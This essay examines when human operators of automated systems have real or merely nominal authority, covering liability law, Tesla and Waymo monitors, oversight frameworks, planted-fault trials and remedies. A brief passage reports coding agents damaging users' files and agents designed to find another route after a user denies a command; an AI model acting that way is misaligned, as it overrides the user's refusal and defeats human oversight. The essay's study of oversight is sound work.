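An employer that gives a reviewer one minute for a four-minute check is not buying much error detection. It may still get its money's worth, because an operator who catches nothing can save a company from liability or keep its permits valid. A company gains by keeping an operator if

*C* < *f* × *r* × *L* + *S* + *R*.

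*C* is the operator's yearly cost. The losses prevented are *f* × *r* × *L*, where *f* is the number of serious failures a year, *r* is the chance that the operator rescues the situation, and *L* is the cost of a failure when nobody does. *S* is the liability that the operator's presence shifts away from the company. *R* is the profit the company would lose without a human there, because a regulator requires one or customers want one.

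Suppose a company runs a driverless shuttle around a town centre with an attendant on board, a self-employed contractor who costs $80,000 a year. The shuttle has one serious failure every ten years, which does $1 million of harm unless the attendant prevents it. If the harm occurs, the attendant's insurer ends up paying 20% and the company pays the rest. The town's permit requires an attendant and is worth $70,000 a year in profit.

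| Chance of rescue | Losses prevented | Liability shifted | Profit from permit | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $90,000 | $2,000 | $70,000 | $162,000 |
| 50% | $50,000 | $10,000 | $70,000 | $130,000 |
| 10% | $10,000 | $18,000 | $70,000 | $98,000 |
| 0% | $0 | $20,000 | $70,000 | $90,000 |

The company gains by keeping the attendant even when the attendant can do nothing. Without the permit, the attendant would need at least a 75% chance of rescuing a failure to justify the cost. The company shifts more liability as the attendant's control shrinks, because fewer failures are rescued and more harm results.

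This arithmetic is also a reason to be less cynical about such jobs. The company has no financial reason to remove an attendant who lacks good training or controls, but it still has a reason to pay for better ones, because raising the chance of rescue from zero to 50% would be worth $40,000 a year to it.

### When a company can shift liability

Employers usually pay for their employees' negligence. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, makes an employer liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, even if the managers did nothing wrong. If the shuttle's attendant were an employee who fell asleep, the company would gain little in a civil case by pointing this out, because it would help prove the victim's claim.

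The employer can sometimes try to recover the money from the employee, though few employees could pay $1 million. In the English case *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver had reversed into his father, who worked for the same firm. The firm's insurer paid the father and then sued the son in the firm's name, and the House of Lords allowed it. Insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded or acted wilfully.

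Employing an operator gives a company more protection against prosecution and bad publicity. After the Tempe crash, only Uber's operator faced a criminal charge. American courts can convict a company of an employee's crime, while English law has generally required that someone senior be guilty. In both countries, prosecutors can charge the operator alone.

Companies can shift more civil liability when the human is not an employee. The *Benavides* jury put two-thirds of the responsibility on the driver, who was a customer, and this reduced Tesla's share of the compensation by about $86 million. Independent professionals can also bear liability. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that Barclays Bank was not vicariously liable for a doctor's alleged sexual assaults on people he was examining for jobs at the bank, because he was in business for himself.

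American law also generally does not hold a company liable for an independent contractor's negligence. Exceptions include cases where the company chose the contractor carelessly or the work is especially dangerous. If the company dictates how the contractor does the job, a court may decide that the contractor is really an employee.

These old rules matter for AI because, as Ramakrishnan expects in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the common law of torts will be the main way of governing advanced AI in the United States until regulation becomes stronger. When a company sells a coding agent and asks users to approve the agent's commands, the operator is a customer, which is better for the company than if the operator were an employee. Victims can still sue over a defective design, as they did in *Benavides*.

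### Making the right party pay

Many economists think liability should fall on the least-cost avoider, meaning whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this principle for situations in which bargaining has costs. Bloomberg Opinion's *Who should be held liable for AI’s harms?* uses it to argue against making AI companies liable, and compares them to email providers whose services bank robbers use to plan a robbery. The article attributes the principle to the Coase theorem, but that theorem holds that if everyone affected can bargain at no cost, they will find the cheapest solution whoever is liable.

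Suppose the shuttle's attendant can no longer stop a failure from causing harm, and a sensor costing $45,000 a year would halve the number of failures, preventing $50,000 of harm a year. The company pays for only 80% of the harm, so it would save $40,000 and decide against the sensor. The attendant's insurer would save the other $10,000, so it could offer to pay part of the price if it knew about the sensor. A pedestrian could not make that deal in advance, and thousands of separate customers would struggle to. The company can prevent the harm most cheaply, and it would buy the sensor if it had to pay for all of the harm.

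Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, accepts that neither developers nor the organisations deploying AI can fully anticipate what it will do. Developers can still test for errors, limit what the system may do and make it easy to stop, none of which a user with a misleading display can do. These measures do not require predicting each mistake, so they weaken any objection from developers that they cannot prevent what they cannot foresee.

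Some Harvard researchers draw a similar conclusion from medieval English animal law. They compare a risky AI system under human control to a dangerous dog with an owner (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*). On this view, hospitals would be accountable for AI that prioritises emergency patients, and manufacturers for self-driving cars.

Users also need a reason to be careful. A driver who will never have to pay for a crash has less reason to put down a phone, even though doing so takes little effort. When a driver and a manufacturer can each easily prevent a crash, making each liable for their own carelessness gives both a reason to act. This is a good reason to divide responsibility in a case like *Benavides*, but not to charge the shuttle's attendant, because being careful doesn't help someone who cannot prevent the failure. A manufacturer that has to pay for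 crashes can also discipline careless users by raising their subscription price or locking them out.

### Tesla's safety monitors

Tesla opened its Robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee, called a safety monitor, in the front passenger seat. According to Electrek, monitors had buttons to stop the car or have it pull over. They had no steering wheel or pedals. Engadget's *Tesla’s first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas* describes in-car buttons that let riders do the same two things, so a monitor's main advantages over a passenger may have been training and attention.

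Sometimes the monitor in a Tesla Robotaxi only needed to stop the car. Futurism describes one who prevented a collision by tapping "Stop in Lane" when the car was turning into a space that a UPS truck was backing into. But a stop button cannot get a stuck car moving again. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good And Little Else* describes another monitor who had to get out in the middle of the road, sit in the driver's seat and make a left turn by hand.

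When Tesla launched in Austin, Texas law did not require a monitor or anyone else in a driverless car, and it treated the owner of the driving system as the operator for traffic offences. The monitors were also Tesla employees, so they could have given the company little protection from civil liability. In California, Tesla's permits required a driver, and Levin (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Promised Self-Driving Cars For Years* that the company's Bay Area monitors sat behind the wheel. The federal road safety regulator contacted Tesla a day after the Austin launch, after riders had posted videos of cars behaving unexpectedly, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *U.S. regulators are circling after Tesla's Robotaxi launch included unexpected behavior*.

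Tesla then changed the monitors' role in stages:

- **1 September 2025:** Tesla extended the service to highways and moved the monitor to the driver's seat, Electrek reports.
- **22 January 2026:** It began offering Austin rides without monitors, in only "a few" cars at first, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026).
- **August 2026:** A volunteer project had logged 170 Austin rides in 54 cars over two weeks, all without a monitor. The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* adds that a passenger had recently filmed one of the cars driving through a line of plastic bollards.
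- **By November 2026:** Tesla was using Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, in some cities, as AFP's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026) reports.

Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* describes an emergency button that signals the car to pull over and connects the rider to support staff, so the person on board with a stop button is now the customer.

### Waymo's remote assistants

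Waymo employs people who help its driverless taxis remotely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. They do not watch the cars continuously. When a car's software has low confidence about something, such as how to get around an obstacle, it sends them a question, and it can reject their answer.

Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, also told the US senator Edward Markey that its remote staff could only give advice. But Tesla told him that its remote staff can, as a last resort, take control of a car moving at 2 mph or less and drive it at up to 10 mph.

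Remote advice is much cheaper than a person in every car. With seventy remote assistants on duty around the clock, Waymo was paying for 11,760 hours of work a week. It was providing about 400,000 rides a week, so this came to roughly 106 seconds of assistance per ride, which would cost 88 cents at $30 an hour. A monitor in the car on the same wage would add $10 to a 20-minute ride. The remote assistants can easily be worth 88 cents a ride if they free cars that would otherwise block a street and lose fares.

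Operators can also cause harm, which has to be subtracted from the losses they prevent. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a Waymo that had correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin. The car sent a query about whether the bus had active signals, and a remote assistant in Michigan wrongly answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and five human drivers passed the bus too. But the assistant had no formal control of the car and still changed what it did, which is the reverse of a nominal operator's position.

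In another case, a Waymo hit a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant helped after the collision by calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the kerb.

### What outsiders can tell about motive

A company that keeps an operator probably expects the benefits to exceed the cost, but the decision alone does not show which benefits it expects. Changes in the operator's role are more informative. Tesla put human monitors in its Austin cars when Texas did not require them, so it presumably wanted safety, public trust or both. Jalopnik repeats Electrek's view that Tesla left the driver's seat empty because it looked better. But Tesla moved the monitor into that seat when the cars began using highways, which suggests that it cared about control. A new Texas law on driverless vehicles took effect the same day, so Tesla may also have been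 thinking about regulators.

Tesla's removal of the monitors is just as ambiguous. Musk had repeatedly promised to remove them by the end of 2025, as Electrek points out, and Tesla missed that deadline by only three weeks. The cars may have become good enough to drive without monitors. But a visible human can cost a company money if investors take the monitor as proof that the car cannot drive itself. In that case *R* is negative, and the company has a reason to remove even an operator who prevents some crashes.

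Companies that depend on permits have the opposite incentive. In November 2026 Waymo restricted its freeway service after a ban in California, according to AFP's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026). In experiments, a passive reviewer made decisions seem only slightly fairer, so a company probably gains more from keeping a human to satisfy a regulator than from keeping one to win public approval.

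Outsiders cannot calculate the losses prevented, because they do not know how often operators step in. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, states that all seven companies he questioned refused to disclose this. An article on AIhub argues that operators continually do corrective work that prevents failures, and the AI then gets the credit. The rescue from the UPS truck became public because a passenger happened to be filming.

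Tesla's safety record is also too short to show that its cars no longer needed monitors. In July 2026 the company reported 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). At the usual 95% confidence level, a clean record of that length is compatible with a rate as high as one incident every 127,000 miles, while American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. Waymo has much better evidence for doing without a human on board. It told Markey that across 127 million driverless miles its cars had been in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas.

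A lawsuit could uncover more evidence, such as budgets or emails in which managers compared a human monitor with a better sensor. Even then, there might be no single motive to find, since the engineers, lawyers and marketing department can want the same person in the car for different reasons.

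## How can real authority be told from symbolic authority?

To tell whether an operator has real authority, we have to look at what they can see, how long they have to act, and what happens to them if they intervene. We can't infer it from the company's reason for keeping them. A shuttle company that hires an attendant only to satisfy its permit may end up with someone who can stop the shuttle in time, while a company that sincerely wants safety may hire someone who can't.

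### What researchers require of an overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. In their view, an overseer is effective if and only if that person has all of the following:

- **Causal power:** they can change what the system does, or at least its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough to recognise the risk and to choose an action that reduces it.
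- **Self-control:** they can decide on that action and carry it through, which an exhausted or drunk person may be unable to do.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk.

A broken stop button gives its operator no causal power, and neither does a right to object in an organisation that ignores objections by default. Sterz and colleagues call these pseudo-options. A worker who can halt a production line has a real option, and therefore causal power, even if halting the line is very expensive. The self-control condition can fail because of the job as well as the person. If supervising a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the oversight is ineffective even when the supervisor is conscientious.

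Sterz and colleagues think the first three conditions are also what make a person morally responsible. It follows that an operator who lacks power or knowledge is not morally responsible for failing to prevent the harm, even if a contract assigns them responsibility. Elish's complaint about moral crumple zones is a special case of this.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, assess human control across the whole system, including its designers and the rules around it. Their account, developed for autonomous weapons, sets two conditions. The first, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and facts, so that it would behave differently if those were different. They illustrate a failure of tracking with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did very well, but only because most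 of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf.

The second condition, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. The condition is not met if, for example, a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

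*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the civilian example of a ration shop that relied on Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. The system did not track the country's constitutional commitment to food, and no identifiable person was effectively responsible when it turned someone away. Kozlovski's *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) applies the tracing condition to the Uber crash in Tempe. Designating the safety driver as responsible would not satisfy the condition unless the driver also had suitable training and a system that made it feasible to act on that responsibility.

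In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that catching a machine's errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. Their framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. Detectability depends on the machine, so training the overseer will not help if a wrong score looks exactly like a right one.

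Gaube and colleagues also distinguish layers of oversight. A radiologist may correct one AI-generated report, an engineer may notice the software getting worse over several months, and a compliance officer may order the hospital's supplier to retrain it. Someone with no authority over individual cases can therefore still have a great deal of influence over how the software handles later ones.

These accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same system. If a car brakes in an emergency faster than its driver could react, the driver is not an effective overseer of the braking by the standard of Sterz and colleagues. By the standard of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the braking may still be under meaningful human control, because engineers who understood it decided when the car should brake. Both conclusions can be correct, but a company asked whether the driver can oversee the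 braking should not answer by citing its engineers' control of the system, which is no evidence that the driver can do anything.

Tracking also does not specify whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon unlawfully may have it under meaningful control. Similarly, a program that rejected exactly the claims an insurer wanted to reject would track the insurer's reasons very well, but that would not protect patients.

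Kevin Baum and Markus Langer worked on both the 2024 and 2026 papers, so the papers' agreement carries less weight than it would from separate teams. Neither paper tests whether overseers who meet its conditions prevent more harm. Gaube and colleagues did apply their framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The framework is therefore a good aid to thinking about oversight, but how well it predicts whether an overseer will prevent harm is unknown.

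### A four-part test

For a particular operator and a particular fault, most of these conditions come down to four questions:

1. Can the operator see the fault?
2. Can they understand it in time?
3. Can they take an action that works?
4. Can they take it without punishment?

The last question stands in for fitting intentions, because outsiders cannot inspect an operator's intentions but can find out what happened to the last person who stopped the system. Punishment can be mild. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers who must file a report after every override may let doubtful outputs pass. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes the principle that overriding should not harm a reviewer's career under a throughput metric. A reviewer with a target of 60 cases an hour who spends an extra five minutes on one case finishes the hour five cases short.

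With this substitution, an overseer can pass the fourth question and still do harm. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist overseer of university admissions who deliberately overrides the system when it ranks people of colour highly. This overseer passes because nobody punishes the overrides.

We can combine the answers by giving each question a probability, on the assumption that the answer to every earlier question was yes:

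The probability that an operator rescues the situation is the probability that they see the problem, multiplied by the probabilities that they understand it in time if they see it, have an action that works if they understand it, and dare to take that action if they have one.

With illustrative probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the product is about 0.32, so the operator prevents only about one failure in three even though three of the four values are high. Multiplying the probabilities does not assume that the steps are independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps.

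If the employer treats people who stop the system so badly that only one in 50 would dare to do it, the last term falls to 0.02 and the chance of a rescue falls below 0.01. Even perfect values for everything else would raise it only to 0.02. The same arithmetic helps decide what to fix first. With the original values, a better display that raised the chance of seeing the fault from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise the chance of a rescue to 0.58, while flawless controls would raise it only to 0.36.

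*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to avoid such invented probabilities. Assessors use a six-point scale to score operational control, human involvement, someone's understanding of the system, and someone's awareness of being responsible for it. They carry the lowest score forward at each step, so a single very bad score rightly determines the result.

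But a weakest-link rule doesn't account for how moderate weaknesses add up. For the values above, it would give 0.5, not 0.32. The assessors also take the highest score anyone achieves at each step, so an engineer's understanding and a driver's sense of responsibility could combine into a good result even though neither person has both. Tracing was supposed to rule out that gap.

### The test applied to five operators

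Each row below concerns one particular fault. A question mark means that the evidence leaves the judgement uncertain.

| Operator and fault | Sees it | Understands it in time | Has an action that works | Can act without punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline captain: airspeed readings fail in cruise | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes (?) |
| Master ashore: ship steers towards another vessel | If the link works (?) | (?) | If the link works | (?) |
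| Tempe operator: car does not brake for a pedestrian | If watching | If watching | Yes | Yes (?) |
| Claims reviewer signing in bulk: computer rejects a valid claim | No | No | Yes (?) | (?) |
| User of a coding agent: agent requests a harmful command | Sometimes | Sometimes | Usually (?) | Yes (?) |

The captain's weak point is understanding, as it was for the pilots in Casner's simulator. The law protects captains who depart from the rules in an emergency, but it is harder to know how airlines treat captains whose caution costs money.

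The master ashore is the least certain case because the code for autonomous ships is so new. It will take some years of operation to learn whether masters get the simple override and ample time the code describes.

Whether the Tempe operator had real authority depends on whether we mean this operator or operators in general. An attentive person had two to four seconds and a working brake, so whoever sat in that seat had real authority over the crash. A company designing the job needs to know how many operators would still be attentive after driving the same route 73 times. If only half would be, the first term of the formula is 0.5 before any fault occurs. We can blame the operator because an attentive person had time to brake, and also blame the company if it designed a job in which many operators would stop paying attention.

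The claims reviewer could presumably have approved a claim that the computer had flagged, but that power is of very little use to a doctor who does not open the patient's file. If the same doctor had five minutes with the file, the first two answers would probably change to yes, even though the doctor's qualifications and formal powers would be the same.

Review by a coding agent's user can fail at several points. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the request did not give the user enough information, with some reports falling into both groups. People chose which incidents to report, so these numbers do not give a failure rate, but they suggest that the most common problem is that no one reviewed the agent's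 actions.

Refusing a request may not be enough either. Salerno and colleagues note that agents are designed to look for another way to finish a task after a user denies permission. A user who refuses a command to delete a folder therefore cannot be sure that the agent won't delete it another way. The timing of the request also matters. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes, someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a later command.

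### What to measure

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* contrasts checklists with experiments. An auditor with a checklist confirms, for example, that a stop button exists and that someone has told the overseer about automation bias. This is quick, but a company can tick every box and still have an overseer who catches nothing. An experiment gives evidence about what overseers catch, but it is expensive, requires expertise to run, and may produce results that don't apply to another workplace. The paper suggests running an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear result.

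It seems better to adopt the stricter rule of requiring a trial to show that an operator has real authority. A checklist can still show that the operator lacks it, for example if there is no stop button. Without the trial requirement, companies can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible. Longo (2026) raises a similar concern in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, that logs and audit trails may support an operator's judgement or merely demonstrate control on paper.

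*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental load and recovery, not just whether an approval button exists. The following measures cover most of that, though an organisation can fool itself with any of them.

In a planted-fault trial, managers introduce known faults and count how many the operator stops before they would have done harm. This is the most informative measure because it tests every step from noticing a fault to stopping it in time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* treats missed faults as direct evidence that a user's judgement has degraded.

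Trials with planted faults overstate how well operators catch faults if the operators expect a test, because they watch more closely than usual, or if the faults are familiar. The number of faults is also often small. If an operator catches 16 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 58% to 92%. In most exercises, operators also lose nothing by stopping the machine, so the results don't show whether they would be punished for a real stop. To test that, managers would have to plant a fault on a busy day, when a stop would put the operator behind on their targets. Finally, the trial needs a comparison in which the same faults occur with no operator present, because the machine might have recovered from some of them by itself.

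**Correct and incorrect overrides.** An operator who stops everything will catch every planted fault, so a trial also needs sound cases that the operator should leave alone. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment that compares human approval of each action, automated review, and rules that users write themselves. The researchers record how many of an agent's excessive actions each method blocks and how many necessary actions the agent completes.

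In ordinary work, someone has to decide which overrides were correct, and the outcome can be a poor guide. A captain who diverts because of a fire warning has probably decided well even if there was no fire. There may be no agreed answer on whether a decision was fair, because definitions of fairness conflict. Sterz and colleagues add that people in badly designed jobs sometimes override a system to feel needed.

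Approvals are no easier to interpret. Salerno and colleagues point out that this matters for software that learns from past approvals which actions an agent may take without asking. The software could give the agent more freedom because a tired user kept approving its requests.

A reviewer with too little time per case cannot do a real review, but having enough time does not guarantee one. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who caught a silent defect took much longer than those who missed it, but some of that difference may be time they spent fixing the defect after finding it. Requiring everyone to take longer would not necessarily lead them to catch more defects.

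Asking people how carefully they checked might provide some further evidence. Participants in that study rated their thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 when they caught a defect and 3.49 when they missed it, while their confidence hardly differed. Since they gave the ratings afterwards, finding a defect may have made them feel more thorough. The ratings would also stop being useful once anyone's bonus depended on them.

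An investigator can test whether operators have real authority by comparing the later appraisals, shifts and pay of people who stopped the system with those of similar colleagues who did not. The most revealing cases are reasonable stops that turned out to be unnecessary, since few managers punish someone who has just prevented a disaster. But in workplaces where people are most afraid to stop the system, nobody does, so the records contain no punishments. An anonymous survey of what operators think would happen to them if they stopped it could fill some of this gap. Both the records and the survey are much stronger evidence than a written promise not to retaliate.

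### Choosing a remedy

If the test finds a weak point that the organisation can repair, the natural remedy is to strengthen the role. Operators can train on cases where the machine is known to be wrong, and they can regularly do the task without it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends that whoever approves an AI's output should not benefit from the approval. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who has to pick the best job candidates and also guard against unfair selection. If the manager can correct an unfairness only by inviting candidates who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict, and the company should give them to different people.

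Giving human reviewers more cases is usually a mistake. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds each. They were told that university regulations required a human to do this. Participants often tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for borderline marks and the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make. An employer could therefore give reviewers fewer, better chosen cases. But the choice of cases, which will often be made by other software, then limits which errors a human can catch.

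Training can't help when a failure happens faster than a person can respond, so the machine has to reach a safe state by itself, as Bainbridge argued for reactors. Suppose an automatic monitor detects 60% of faults and brings the machine to a safe stop in 95% of those cases. It would prevent 57% of the failures, compared with 32% for the operator in the earlier example. If the two fail independently, together they would prevent about 71%. If both rely on the same sensor, the operator may prevent almost no additional failures.

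This remedy requires a safe state. A small drone can often land, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new hazard, and the Patriot crew had no safe option if the missile was real. Sometimes changing the surroundings is easier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated vehicles that cannot deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians. For systems of many interacting AI agents, Gaube and colleagues think that real-time oversight may be infeasible and that developers may need to build in limits before anyone uses the system.

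The third remedy is to remove the operator and name an organisation that will answer for the system, as British law does for cars that the government authorises as self-driving. Supporters of removal can overlook the failures that an operator prevents. An operator who prevents a third of serious failures is worth keeping unless the same money would prevent more harm elsewhere. The case for removal is strong when the operator has almost no chance of preventing a failure and is there mainly to take the blame.

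The tracing condition requires a human being who understands the system, so naming a company does not satisfy it. The company should also record who approved the alarm threshold, who set the machine's operating limits and who decided that it could run without an operator. Those people need the power to withdraw the machine from service, or their authority will be as nominal as the operator's was. If no remedy reduces the risk enough, the remaining choice is not to use the system.

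### Witnesses, contacts and answerable officials

An operator who fails the test may still be worth employing. The Therac-25 operator in Texas had almost no way of knowing that her machine was delivering overdoses, but her memory of what she had typed helped a physicist find the fault. After a Waymo car hit a student, a remote assistant called the emergency services. An attendant who cannot steer a driverless shuttle can still help a passenger in a wheelchair or calm a frightened one.

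An official who answers for a computer's decisions is a harder case. Kozlovski distinguishes three senses of moral responsibility. Someone is accountable if they are a proper target for blame or sanctions, which requires knowledge and control. They are answerable if they can explain or justify what was done. An action is attributable to them if it reflects their own values. An official could be answerable for a refused benefit without being accountable for the computer's error, provided they know the rules and can see why the computer refused it.

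Many officials would not meet that condition. Kozlovski discusses an imaginary hiring executive, Herbert, who rejects an applicant, April, because an accredited computer system advised against her. The system did so because it is biased against Black women. If Herbert cannot find out why, he cannot explain the decision to April. She has someone to complain to, which is better than nothing, but he is not yet an answerable official.

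This is a good reason to keep some people who have little control, as long as their employer describes the job honestly and equips them to do it. A witness needs a clear view and a way to preserve the record. A contact needs to be reachable and able to send help. An official needs the reasons for the decision and, ideally, the power to reopen it. Their employer should not call them drivers or controllers, and courts should not punish them for failing to control the machine. It may be fair to punish a shuttle attendant who ignores an injured passenger, because the attendant could have helped.
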